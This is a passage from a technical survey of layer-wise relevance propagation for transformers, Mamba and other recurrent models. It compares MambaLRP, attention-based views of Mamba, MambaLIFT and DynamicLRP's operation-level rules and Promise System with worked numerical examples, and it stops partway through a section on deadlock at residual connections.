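| LLaMA 2 and 3 | supported |
| Gemma 3 | supported |
| Qwen 2 | supported |
| Qwen 3 | experimental; attributions lean towards the first token |
| BERT | supported |
| GPT-2 | supported; works best when explaining the difference between two outputs |
| Vision transformers | supported |

Mixtral and T5 aren't on this list, although AttnLRP's largest improvement over CP-LRP was on Mixtral. According to the documentation, the list is incomplete and the rest can be found in the code.

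To add a new language model, a developer creates a file for it and makes the following changes, which LXT documents with code:

1. In the feed-forward block, pass relevance through the activation function unchanged.
2. If the block has a gate, halve the gradient at the product.
3. In attention, halve the gradient at the product of queries and keys, and again at the product of weights and values. If one fused function computes all of attention, halve the gradients of the queries and keys that go in and of the output that comes out.
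4. In each normalisation layer, stop the gradient through the standard deviation.

The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it is identical to gradient times input. Finally, the developer registers the file in LXT's table of models. LXT's ready-made patches cover most of this work if the model follows the usual structure of Hugging Face, the main public library of transformer code. Developers can also edit the model's source directly, which is easier, but the edited copy may stop working because Hugging Face regularly updates its models.

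For a conventional transformer this takes little work, and Lee and colleagues' operation-level program, DynamicLRP, would save a developer little more than writing a file of patches. The work grows when a model contains something that the four steps don't cover, such as an expert router or a new positional encoding. The developer then has to derive a rule, decide which values should receive relevance, and test the result. Even familiar designs need testing, as the skewed attributions for Qwen 3 show.

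## The case for architecture-specific rules in Mamba models

The transformer rules for linear layers and root-mean-square normalisation carry over to Mamba unchanged. But a Mamba block has no softmax, and it multiplies input-dependent values in different places from a transformer: the SiLU activation, the state update, and the gate that multiplies the block's two branches. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed MambaLRP around these components. They started from gradient times input, compared the total relevance at each component's input and output, and repaired those where the totals differed.

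### The SiLU activation

For SiLU, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, the product rule gives

$$x\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2$$

The first term is the relevance that arrives from above, and the second is surplus. If $\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = 1$ and $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 and the surplus is 0.42, so the input receives 2.18. For $x = -2$, the surplus is still 0.42 but the output is only −0.24, so the input receives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. This happens for every input below about −1.28, where SiLU slopes downwards.

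MambaLRP holds the factor $\sigma(x)$ in SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$, constant. This makes the function linear in $x$, so the input receives exactly the relevance of the output, as under LRP's usual rule for activations. SiLU's ratio of output to input stays between 0 and 1, so relevance can't grow without bound near zero as it does for a plain sigmoid activation.

### The selective state update

The state update needs more careful bookkeeping, because an input $x_t$ affects the new state both directly and through the parameters $A_t$ and $B_t$, and it also determines $C_t$, which the model uses to read the output from the state. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare two groups of values. One contains the current input $x_t$ and the old state $h_{t-1}$. The other contains what the model computes from them, namely the new state $h_t$ and the previous output $y_{t-1}$. To make the grouping work, they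 copy each input into the state, so that $C_{t-1}$ becomes a function of $h_{t-1}$. The model's output stays the same. With $\theta_t = (A_t, B_t, C_{t-1})$, gradient times input gives

$$R(x_t) + R(h_{t-1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t}\left(\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial x_t}x_t + \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}h_{t-1}\right)$$

The last term is the surplus. It would vanish if the parameters didn't depend on the input, as in the older state-space models.

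The simple gated update from earlier, $h_t = (1 - g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, shows how large the error can be. Suppose the old state is 4, the input is 10, and the gate is the sigmoid of a fixed multiple of the input. The surplus is then $(x_t - h_{t-1})\,g_t(1 - g_t)\ln\frac{g_t}{1 - g_t}$. With a gate of 0.9, the new state is 9.4 and the surplus is 1.19. With a gate of 0.1, the new state is 4.6 and the surplus is −1.19, so about a quarter of the relevance is lost in one step.

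MambaLRP holds $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant and so treats the selective model as an ordinary state-space model whose parameters happen to have these values. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ then applies. Feature $i$ of the input receives

$$R(x_{t,i}) = \sum_j \frac{x_{t,i}\,b_{ij}}{\sum_k x_{t,k}\,b_{kj} + \sum_k h_{t-1,k}\,a_{kj}}\,R(h_{t,j})$$

where $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are the weights in $A_t$ and $B_t$ that lead from feature $i$ to state entry $j$. The old state receives the corresponding share, plus its share of $y_{t-1}$. In the example with a gate of 0.9, the input gets 9 and the old state gets 0.4.

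Those shares add up to 9.4, but the new token gets no relevance for also cutting the old state's contribution from 4 to 0.4. CP-LRP has the same limitation because it holds attention weights constant.

### The output gate

After these two repairs, and leaving biases aside, each branch of the block is linear in the input, so their product $y = z_A z_B$ is quadratic. Gradient times input assigns the full product to each branch:

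$$x\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}(z_A z_B + z_A z_B) = 2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y$$

Suppose $x = 2$, the state-space branch computes $z_A = 3x = 6$, and the gate branch computes $z_B = 2x = 4$. The output is $6x^2 = 24$. Its derivative is $12x = 24$, and multiplying it by the input gives 48.

This doubling can change the ranking of the inputs because it does not affect every path equally. Each block's residual connection bypasses the gate. In the example, the block passes on $2 + 24 = 26$, but gradient times input assigns it $2 + 48 = 50$, so the residual path's share falls from 8% to 4%. The distortion builds up over many blocks because some paths cross more gates than others.

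MambaLRP uses the equal split, so each branch receives 12 units and the total is 24. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested holding the gate branch constant, which would conserve relevance too, but it scored lower. They ruled out holding the state-space branch constant because that branch carries information from distant tokens.

Like CP-LRP, MambaLRP runs as gradient times input with some values detached. On the 130-million-parameter Mamba, one explanation took 0.43 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds for unmodified gradient times input and about 23 seconds for integrated gradients. With Mamba's optimised GPU code, the times fell to 0.031, 0.034 and 0.97 seconds.

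Biases still absorb some relevance, and how much depends on the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found only small gaps between the summed relevance and the score for the 130M language model and for Vim-S, a Mamba image model. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) later applied MambaLRP to VMamba, another image model, and measured median gaps of 31% for the small version and 19% for the large one. VMamba has layer normalisation with learned shifts and feed-forward blocks with biases, neither of which Vim-S has.

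### The main benchmark

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned language models of three sizes on four classification tasks: sentiment in SST-2 film reviews, the occupation in short medical biographies, the logical relation between two sentences in SNLI, and the emotion in tweets. They also tested Vim-S on ImageNet photographs. The table gives perturbation scores, computed from the model's output for the predicted class. The scale of that output varies between models and tasks, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

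| Task | Model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Attention rollout | MambaAttr | LRP without Mamba rules | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 130M | 0.078 | 0.857 | 0.657 | 1.190 | – | 1.978 |
| SST-2 | 1.4B | −0.106 | 0.216 | 0.431 | 0.626 | 0.961 | 1.248 |
| SST-2 | 2.8B | −0.043 | 0.322 | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.820 | 1.157 |
| Biographies | 130M | 0.200 | 1.296 | 2.228 | 3.126 | 2.217 | 3.906 |
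| Biographies | 1.4B | −0.634 | 1.065 | 1.076 | 3.006 | 3.456 | 4.234 |
| Biographies | 2.8B | −1.434 | 1.937 | 2.241 | 5.326 | 5.305 | 7.083 |
| SNLI | 130M | −0.039 | 0.453 | 0.242 | 0.513 | 0.673 | 0.989 |
| SNLI | 1.4B | −0.039 | 0.218 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.656 | 0.897 |
| SNLI | 2.8B | 0.083 | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.343 | 0.731 | 0.899 |
| Emotion | 130M | −0.787 | 1.808 | 0.389 | 2.003 | 3.079 | 3.523 |
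| Emotion | 1.4B | −0.409 | 2.010 | 1.483 | 4.706 | 5.199 | 5.397 |
| Emotion | 2.8B | −1.533 | 4.314 | 0.530 | 3.849 | 5.094 | 5.637 |
| ImageNet | Vim-S | −0.018 | 1.217 | 2.427 | 2.676 | 2.548 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP performs best in every row. The column to its left is the most informative comparison, because that version of LRP uses the epsilon rule and CP-LRP's normalisation rule but has no special rules for the state update or the gate. Adding the Mamba rules raises the score by 85% on Vim-S but by only 4% on the emotion task with the 1.4B model. On the two larger language models, LRP without them achieves 72% to 97% of MambaLRP's improvement over gradient times input. Most of that improvement probably comes from the normalisation rule, as it did for CP-LRP in transformers. Of the Mamba-specific rules, the one for the state update matters most.

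On Vim-S, the gain comes almost entirely from the new rules. MambaLRP also applies the gamma rule to this model's convolutions, but it scores 4.684 without that rule. On VMamba, by contrast, Kakati and Puhan found that switching MambaLRP's convolutions from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised the score from 1.89 to 3.85. A good rule for the state update therefore doesn't remove the need to choose rules for ordinary layers, and the right choice can differ between two Mamba models for images.

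Three of the methods compared with MambaLRP may have performed worse than they could have. Code for the attention-based methods (attention rollout and MambaAttr) existed only for image models, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own versions for text. Integrated gradients depends heavily on its baseline input. On the small VMamba, Kakati and Puhan got a score of 0.42 with a mean-colour image as the baseline and 2.54 with an average over four noise images. Even the better figure is well below MambaLRP's 3.88 on the same images.

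Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used MambaLRP to find a case where a model gave the right answer for the wrong reason. They hid a passkey, 6300, in a long filler text, and a 2.8B model completed it correctly. According to MambaLRP, however, the model took the last digits from a decoy sentence, "Pass the key to room 6300". An accuracy test alone would have missed this. Deleting the decoy and rerunning the model would test the explanation directly.

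### Mamba as a form of attention

The rival approach rewrites Mamba so that people can reuse explanation methods for transformers. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start from the same unrolled sum as the three-step example earlier. The weight of input $j$ in output $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right)B_j$$

These weights form a matrix that depends on the input, much like a matrix of attention weights. Mamba computes one such matrix per channel, so the smallest vision Mamba has 384 per layer, while a comparable transformer has three, one per attention head.

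Attention rollout averages the matrices over the channels, adds an identity matrix for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. The row for the classification token, which the model uses for its prediction, becomes the heatmap. This heatmap is the same for every class. MambaAttr makes it class-specific by multiplying the averaged weights by the gradient of the block's output and setting negative values to zero.

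Rezaei Jafari and colleagues mainly object that an attention weight isn't a contribution. For example, if $A_t = 0.5$ and $B_t = C_t = 1$ at every step, and the inputs are 8, 2 and −1, the weights in the third output are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the last token ranks first. Multiplying each weight by its input gives contributions of 2, 1 and −1, so the last token is the only one that lowered the output. MambaLRP holds the parameters constant and uses the same weights, but it multiplies them by the inputs, keeps the signs, and propagates relevance through the rest of the network.

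Their benchmark tested only the original attention view, which covers the state update and leaves the convolution, the SiLU and the gate out of the matrix. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, put them back in by writing the whole block as one matrix:

$$H = W\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

$M$ contains the convolution, $Z$ the sigmoids from SiLU, and $W$ the gate's values. The wider matrix made a large difference. It reduced the area under the model's accuracy curve from 16.6 to 11.4 when the most relevant image patches were removed first (lower is better), and raised it from 39.6 to 51.3 when the least relevant were removed first (higher is better). MambaLRP might have a smaller lead over this version, but the published scores can't be used to confirm this because one test tracks accuracy and the other tracks the score of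 the predicted class.

The attention view beats MambaLRP on one published test. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in the conference version of *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, measured how well heatmaps matched the outline of the main object in ImageNet photographs. Their method classified 74.7% of pixels correctly and MambaLRP 71.2%. Wolf and colleagues' wider matrix reached 79.6%. But a heatmap scores well on this test by covering the whole object, whatever the model relied on. In one of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' examples, MambaLRP highlighted a Chinese watermark that had influenced the prediction, which an outline test would count as a mistake.

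A full matrix for each channel also takes memory that grows with the square of the text's length, which Mamba was built to avoid. A classifier needs only one row, and reusing the running products makes the time to compute it proportional to the length. Pitorro and Treviso instead break down interactions between individual tokens in *LaTIM* (2025), which they tested on copying, translation and retrieval. Their results suggest that Mamba recalls long contexts poorly because its focus on relevant tokens is sparse and decays with distance.

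### Relevance for the selection parameters

MambaLIFT, Kakati and Puhan's own method, gives relevance to the parameters that MambaLRP holds constant. It explains the difference between the model's score for an image and its score for a reference image. For a product $y = ab$ with reference values $a_0$ and $b_0$, and changes $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the rule is

$$R_a = b_0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a_0\,\Delta b + \tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

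If both reference values are zero, this gives the equal split. For the product of the step size, $B_t$, and the input, each factor gets the effect of its own change, half of each effect it shares with one other factor, and a third of the effect shared by all three.

This captures the forgetting that MambaLRP leaves out. Suppose the old state is 4 in both the image and the reference, but $A_t$ falls from 0.9 in the reference to 0.1 in the image. The state's contribution drops from 3.6 to 0.4, and the whole change of −3.2 goes to $A_t$ and then to the inputs that determined it.

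MambaLIFT did slightly better than MambaLRP in the perturbation test. On 1,000 images that Kakati and Puhan hadn't used for tuning, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the small VMamba, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the large one. When they blurred the pixels instead, the two methods scored almost the same.

Even this small gain may not come from the selection parameters. On the tuning images, MambaLIFT with a mean-colour reference reached at most 3.83, while MambaLRP reached 3.85. MambaLIFT scored higher, at 4.10, only when Kakati and Puhan averaged its explanations over four noise references. The choice of reference also changes the heatmaps drastically, with a rank correlation of only 0.11 between heatmaps made with a mean-colour reference and those made with a black one.

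Kakati and Puhan then reset the selection parameters to their reference values, one block at a time, and measured the drop in the model's score. The rank correlation between this drop and the relevance of those parameters was −0.09. For the content that enters the state, it was 0.29, which is still modest. MambaLIFT conserves relevance almost perfectly, so here too conservation is a poor guide to what happens when the model's internal values are changed. Relevance agreed with the measured effect for very small changes, which suggests that the large resets set off interactions that a division into separate shares can't represent.

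Holding the selection parameters constant therefore seems to do little harm on image classification, at least as measured by perturbation scores. It might do more harm on tasks where the model has to forget selectively, such as copying marked tokens from random positions. The results also don't test MambaLRP's gate rule, because the VMamba models used have no output gate. MambaLIFT is also much slower, taking 8.7 seconds per image on the small model against 0.06 when it processes the four references one at a time, though part of the difference comes from its higher numerical precision.

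### Newer recurrent models and hybrids

Several newer recurrent models store their state as a matrix $S_t$, to which each token adds a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$. *OSDN* (2026) compares their updates, which can be written as follows:

| Model | State update |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | $S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| RWKV-6 | $S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$ |
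| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$ |

If the keys and coefficients stay fixed, each of these updates is linear in the old state and the new value, so MambaLRP's rule for the state update fits them all. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that their rules also suit other recent architectures with similar components, such as multiplicative gates. But there seems to be no published test of hand-written LRP rules on Mamba-2, RWKV-6 or either DeltaNet model, or on hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention.

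DeltaNet would be a particularly useful test because it overwrites its memory deliberately. For a key of length 1, multiplying the update by $k_t$ gives

$$S_t k_t = (1 - \beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$$

The value stored under the key follows the same gated update as in the earlier example. A token that replaces an old fact with a new one would get relevance for adding the new fact but none for deleting the old one.

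The attention view has been developed further for these models. Wolf and colleagues derive matrices for Mamba-2, RWKV and Griffin. Griffin combines a gated recurrence with attention, and their matrix covers only the recurrent part. Mamba-2 normalises the result after its gate, which they represent with an extra diagonal matrix of the measured scales, in effect holding those scales constant. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf tested their method on two Mamba-2 models with 130 and 790 million parameters. They restored the words of multiple-choice science questions from most to least relevant and got areas under the probability curve of 0.872 and 0.885. They report no competing method on the same models, so these figures don't show whether the attention view is a good choice for Mamba-2.

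In a hybrid model, rules that work well for each layer could also be inconsistent with each other. AttnLRP assigns relevance to the queries and keys that determine where attention goes, but MambaLRP assigns none to the parameters that determine what the state keeps. A token that directs information would therefore get credit for this in the attention layers but not in the recurrent ones. CP-LRP would be more consistent with MambaLRP, but it did worse than AttnLRP on Llama models, so a developer might have to choose between consistent rules and the best rule for each layer.

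## The case for one rule per tensor operation

DynamicLRP is meant to close gaps such as the lack of tested LRP rules for Mamba-2, RWKV-6 and DeltaNet. Lee and colleagues released the program in December 2025 and revised the accompanying paper in February 2026. It has a propagation rule for each of 47 tensor operations, so a user can explain the outputs of any PyTorch model built only from those operations without writing model-specific code.

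### A short list of operations

New kinds of module keep appearing, but a framework has only a small set of mathematical and shape-changing operations. Once each operation has a rule, any module built from these operations can propagate relevance, including future ones.

Lee and colleagues cite existing software as evidence. They say that AttnLRP's code needed manual changes even between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are closely related, and that fitting unfamiliar models into Zennit takes effort.

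Lee and colleagues propose one relevance rule per tensor operation. Automatic differentiation works the same way: a framework stores a derivative for each operation, so it needs no list of supported architectures. They expect their design to carry over from PyTorch to any other framework that computes gradients this way, because it must keep a similar graph of operations.

The analogy with differentiation is imperfect, however. An operation has only one derivative, but conservation alone doesn't determine how to divide a product's relevance among its factors. Relevance also has no equivalent of the chain rule, which guarantees that correct derivatives of the parts combine into the correct derivative of the whole. Lee and colleagues call the operation-level view mathematically equivalent to the layer-level one because a layer is just a part of the graph, but that holds only if the rules for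 a layer's operations combine into the rule intended for the layer.

### The order of the backward pass

DynamicLRP gives every operation a counter, which starts at the number of later operations that used its result. It also keeps a stack of operations that are ready to pass on relevance. At first the stack holds only the operation that produced the model's output. The program then repeats four steps until the stack is empty:

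1. Take an operation off the stack.
2. Divide its relevance among the operations that supplied its inputs, using the rule for its type.
3. Lower the counter of each of those operations by one.
4. Put any operation whose counter has reached zero on the stack.

A residual connection shows why the counters are necessary. Suppose an operation produces $u = 4$, a feed-forward block turns $u$ into −1, and the residual connection adds the two to get $y = 3$. Two later operations use $u$, so its counter starts at 2. If $y$ has 3 units of relevance, DynamicLRP's addition rule sends 2.4 units directly to $u$ and 0.6 to the block. The counter for $u$ falls to 1, and the 2.4 units are stored at $u$. When the block sends its 0.6 units back to $u$, the counter reaches zero and $u$ passes on all 3 units together.

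Passing on the 2.4 units at once and the 0.6 later would usually give the same attributions, because most LRP rules scale with the incoming relevance. But the program would have to process everything below $u$ twice. A transformer with 24 layers has 48 residual additions, so if the work doubled at each one, the program would visit the first operation about 280 trillion times.

When an operation receives relevance from several places, DynamicLRP normally adds the amounts. For a split, which cuts an array into pieces, it instead joins the pieces' relevances end to end to match the original array. If the traversal reaches an addition whose terms the framework has already discarded, DynamicLRP waits to divide the relevance among them until it has recovered the terms from further down the graph.

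### Rules for the main groups of operations

Many of the 47 operations, such as transposing and slicing, only rearrange, copy or select numbers. For these, each number's relevance must be passed back to its source, and the relevances of any copies must be added. The framework's gradient functions already do this, so DynamicLRP reuses them. Activation functions such as ReLU and GELU also need no new rule, because they pass relevance through unchanged, as in ordinary LRP.

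The program uses the epsilon or gamma rule for linear layers and convolutions. For the matrix products and softmax inside attention, Lee and colleagues build on AttnLRP's rules, which users can turn on or off. In their question-answering tests, they turned these rules on for Flan-T5 and left them off for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. For a vision transformer, they skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the last matrix product in attention, as CP-LRP does. They also set $\gamma$ to 130 for that model's convolution and 0.001 for its linear layers. AttnLRP's developers had used 0.25 for the convolution and 0.05 for most linear layers.

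Lee and colleagues describe DynamicLRP as "the first truly model-agnostic LRP solution". That description fits the code better than it fits these experiments, which still used different hand-chosen rules for different models.

The paper lists elementwise multiplication among its 47 operations but gives no formula for it. It requires every operation to pass on as much relevance as it receives, which rules out the doubling in gradient times input. Holding one factor constant and splitting relevance equally would both meet this requirement. The omission matters because recent models use elementwise multiplication constantly. In a Llama layer, the normalisation, the rotary encoding and the feed-forward gate all use it. Most of the work of designing MambaLRP was deciding how to handle these products in a Mamba block.

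Some of the listed operations are also much larger than a single addition or multiplication. Layer normalisation, batch normalisation, the softmax and an entire attention calculation each count as one operation, because PyTorch can run each of them in a single call. People designed rules by hand for most of these components, so a rule for one of them is effectively a module rule. DynamicLRP can reroute such combined operations or break them into smaller ones that it already handles. But developers keep writing new combined operations to make models faster, such as those in Mamba's optimised GPU code, so the set of operations is small but less fixed than the argument implies.

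### Addition by absolute size

For a sum $c = a + b$, DynamicLRP divides relevance by the absolute sizes of the terms:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c$$

The ordinary proportional rule, which is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$, uses $a/(a+b)$ and $b/(a+b)$ instead. A third option is to give each term half. The table compares the three when the sum has a relevance of 1:

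| Sum | Ordinary proportional rule | Absolute size | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 + (−2) = 1 | 3 and −2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 + (−2.99) = 0.01 | 300 and −299 | 0.501 and 0.499 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The first two rules agree as long as both terms have the same sign. When the signs differ, the ordinary rule may divide by a number close to zero, which can make the shares very large. Sarpong and Commey list this instability as a drawback. Dividing by absolute size avoids it, because neither share can exceed the incoming relevance.

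The drawback is that the shares no longer show which term lowered the result. In 3 + (−2), the second term lowers the sum from 3 to 1. Its leave-one-out score is −2, the same value the ordinary rule assigns. DynamicLRP's rule gives it +0.4, as if it had raised the sum.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, and the program applies the rule to each entry of these two vectors. Where the input and output entries have opposite signs, DynamicLRP gives them relevance shares with the same sign. The ordinary rule would give them shares with opposite signs, and both shares could be large.

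Rules for ResNet, an image classifier with residual connections, required the same choice. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, formulated both an equal split and a split by absolute size. They considered the second more thorough because an equal split ignores how much each branch contributes to a given element. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* reports artifacts in its heatmaps when the two branches' contributions differ in magnitude, and it rescales the contributions before adding them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which rewrites a network so that all its weights are non-negative, splits relevance evenly between the branches. DynamicLRP's addition rule thus has a precedent in a rule for one architecture. Lee and colleagues apply the rule to additions everywhere.

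Over several residual connections, the rule can change which input ranks first. Suppose one entry of a token's vector starts at 1, a value that comes from word A. The first block adds 3, which it computed from word B. The second block also reads word B and subtracts the 3 again:

$$1 + 3 = 4, \qquad 4 + (-3) = 1$$

Word B has no effect on the result. Under the ordinary rule, the second addition assigns 4 units to the earlier sum and −3 to the second block. The first addition divides the 4 units into 1 for word A and 3 for word B. If each block passes its relevance back to its input word, word B gets $3 - 3 = 0$ and word A gets 1, which is correct.

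Under the absolute rule, the second addition gives 4/7 to the earlier sum and 3/7 to the second block. The first addition then gives 1/7 to word A and 3/7 to word B. Word B's total is 6/7, although deleting word B would change nothing. This is an example of Sarpong and Commey's warning that LRP can give relevance to an irrelevant input under certain rules. Exact cancellation is probably rare in trained networks, but partial cancellation distorts the shares in the same direction.

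Applying one addition rule everywhere helps with the learned position vectors in BERT and GPT-2, whose share of relevance Bakish and colleagues wanted to recover. An operation-level program computes that share automatically, because the model adds a position vector like any other tensor, and the user only has to remember to read the result.

### Coverage of 15 models

To check whether 47 operations are enough, Lee and colleagues took the computation graphs of 15 models and counted the nodes for which DynamicLRP has a rule:

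| Model | Input | Nodes covered | Kinds of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | images | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 | images | 339 of 339 | 10 |
| ViT-b-16 | images | 779 of 779 | 16 |
| EfficientNetv2-medium | images | 1,526 of 1,526 | 12 |
| SigLIP-2 | images | 2,178 of 2,178 | 19 |
| Wav2Vec2 | audio | 2,021 of 2,022 | 19 |
| Whisper-small | audio | 2,729 of 2,729 | 22 |
| GPT-2 | text | 885 of 885 | 19 |
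| RoBERTa-large | text | 1,461 of 1,461 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | text | 1,787 of 1,787 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 270M | text | 2,482 of 2,482 | 24 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | text | 2,590 of 2,590 | 18 |
| Flan-T5-large | text | 5,713 of 5,713 | 24 |
| DePlot | images and text | 2,863 of 2,863 | 23 |
| Mamba-130m | text | 3,421 of 3,421 | 26 |

The paper gives DynamicLRP's total coverage as 31,464 of 31,465 nodes, but this is wrong because the rows add up to 30,864 of 30,865. Both numbers are 600 too high, which looks like an addition error. The covered share is 99.997% either way.

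These counts support the claim that models use few kinds of operation. Flan-T5-large has 63 times as many nodes as VGG16 but fewer than three times as many kinds of operation, and no model has more than 26 kinds. The one node without a rule belongs to a weight normalisation step in the speech model Wav2Vec2.

An earlier version of the paper had 24 more gaps, all in Mamba-130m and all from the same variant of the split operation. Mamba-130m has 24 layers, so this was probably one split per layer. Although these 24 nodes are only 0.7% of the graph, a missing rule in every layer can interrupt the backward pass at each one. Adding one rule for the variant closed all 24 gaps and lets DynamicLRP handle this kind of split in any model, whereas a module-based library would have gained support for only one more module.

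The sample leaves out some of the models for which a general method would be most useful. It contains no mixture-of-experts models, no recurrent models newer than Mamba, and no hybrids of recurrent layers and attention.

Coverage only shows that a rule exists for each operation. A program that always assigned all the relevance to an operation's first input would also cover every node and conserve relevance, but its heatmaps would be worthless. For Mamba-130m, full coverage means that DynamicLRP has some rule for the products in the state update and at the output gate. MambaLRP uses a different rule for each, holding the parameters constant in the state update and splitting relevance equally at the gate. We can't tell from the node count whether a single multiplication rule works as well as these two.

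Even layers of the same type may need different rules. Sarpong and Commey describe a strategy by Montavon and colleagues that varies the rule by layer and gave more faithful attributions than any single rule. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) similarly chose a combination of rules for each architecture when it applied LRP to networks trained on data from individual cells, two of them based on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The researchers tried several combinations, measured how strongly the output reacted when they perturbed the most relevant inputs, and kept the most faithful combination.

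An operation-level program could save them from writing the rules separately for each model, but they would still have to run this comparison. Waleed Alasad's autoLRP (2026), another such program, uses some context to pick a rule. It first tags operations with their role, for example which factor of an attention product holds the softmax weights.

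## How operation-level propagation recovers values the framework discarded

DynamicLRP's addition rule needs the values of both terms, but PyTorch doesn't store them for the backward pass. In *derivatives.yaml*, PyTorch's file of derivative formulas, the entry for addition uses only the incoming gradient and the operands' data type, while the entry for matrix multiplication uses both operands. According to PyTorch's *Hooks for autograd saved tensors* (2021), the computation graph keeps references to the values that gradients require, and other intermediate values disappear once the program no longer uses them.

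Lee and colleagues list six operations that can have this problem: addition, summing an array, averaging it, concatenating arrays, stacking them, and unbinding, which cuts an array into slices. Their solution, the Promise System, postpones dividing relevance until the program has rebuilt the missing values from others that the framework kept.

### Postponing the division

When an operation's rule needs operands that are missing, DynamicLRP creates a record called a Promise. It holds the relevance that has arrived, the operands found so far, and each operand's share once the program can calculate it. Two flags show whether all the operands are available and whether the program has passed on all the relevance.

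The Promise has a branch for each missing operand. Each branch follows the graph down to the nearest operation whose output the program can retrieve. Lee and colleagues call such an operation an Arg Node. An exponential qualifies because PyTorch stores its result to compute the gradient. A matrix multiplication can also qualify because the program can multiply the stored operands again.

Suppose a model adds the rows $a = (3, 2)$ and $b = (1, 6)$, and the sum has relevance $(8, 4)$. A matrix multiplication produced the values of $a$ as a column, which the model then transposed into a row. An exponential produced $b$ directly. DynamicLRP proceeds as follows:

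1. At the addition, it finds neither operand, so it stores the relevance $(8, 4)$ in a Promise with two branches.
2. The branch for $a$ reaches the transpose, which has no stored values. The program records the transpose's forward operation and its relevance rule, and moves on.
3. The same branch reaches the matrix multiplication. The program retrieves the column, replays the transpose, and obtains $a = (3, 2)$. It puts the matrix multiplication in a queue, because $b$ is still missing.
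4. The branch for $b$ reaches the exponential, where the program reads $(1, 6)$.
5. The program applies the addition rule. In the first entry, the operands 3 and 1 receive 6 and 2 of the 8 units. In the second, the operands 2 and 6 receive 1 and 3 of the 4 units.
6. The exponential receives $(2, 3)$. The program sends $(6, 1)$ through the transpose's recorded relevance rule, which turns it back into a column, and delivers it to the matrix multiplication. Normal propagation resumes from both operations.

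A branch can cross several operations before it finds a stored value. If it crosses $B$, $C$ and $D$ and then reaches $E$, whose output is $y_E$, the missing operand $x$ and the relevance delivered to $E$ are

$$x = f_B(f_C(f_D(y_E))), \qquad R_E = b_D(b_C(b_B(r)))$$

where $f$ stands for an operation's forward computation, $b$ for its relevance rule, and $r$ for the operand's share. The program replays the forward computations from the bottom up and applies the relevance rules from the top down. It doesn't have to walk through the graph again, because the branch has recorded everything in between.

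Lee and colleagues prove that every search succeeds, because each path down the graph ends at an input or a learned weight, and the framework holds the values of both. The proof assumes that gradient tracking is on for the model's input.

### When an operand is itself a sum

A search often reaches another addition. Suppose a model computes $3 + 1 = 4$ and then $4 + 4 = 8$, and the 8 has 16 units of relevance. The upper addition needs the result of the lower one, which PyTorch didn't store either. DynamicLRP creates a second Promise at the lower addition and attaches it to the branch that led there.

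The program resolves this tree of Promises from the bottom. It finds the 3 and the 1, adds them, and passes the 4 to the upper Promise. Now that both operands of the upper addition are known, the program assigns 8 units of relevance to each. It then divides the lower addition's 8 units into 6 for the 3 and 2 for the 1.

Some operations need a Promise only when a search reaches them. Concatenation is probably one of these, because each piece can receive the relevance of its own entries, whatever their values. But the program has to find every piece to rebuild the concatenated array for an operation higher up.

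The depth of the trees should depend on where a transformer puts its normalisation layers. BERT normalises after each residual addition, so a search that starts at one addition soon meets a normalisation layer, whose output the program can recompute from stored values. GPT-2 and Llama normalise at the start of each block, so their residual additions feed directly into one another. Under the rules above, a search from the last addition would continue through all the earlier ones to the token embeddings. The program would have to rebuild the sums in every layer before it could pass any relevance below the last addition.

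### Deadlock at a residual connection

The Promise System conflicts with the rule that an operation must receive all its relevance before the program visits it. In the earlier example, the residual connection adds $u = 4$ to the feed-forward block's output of −1, and the sum has 3 units of relevance.

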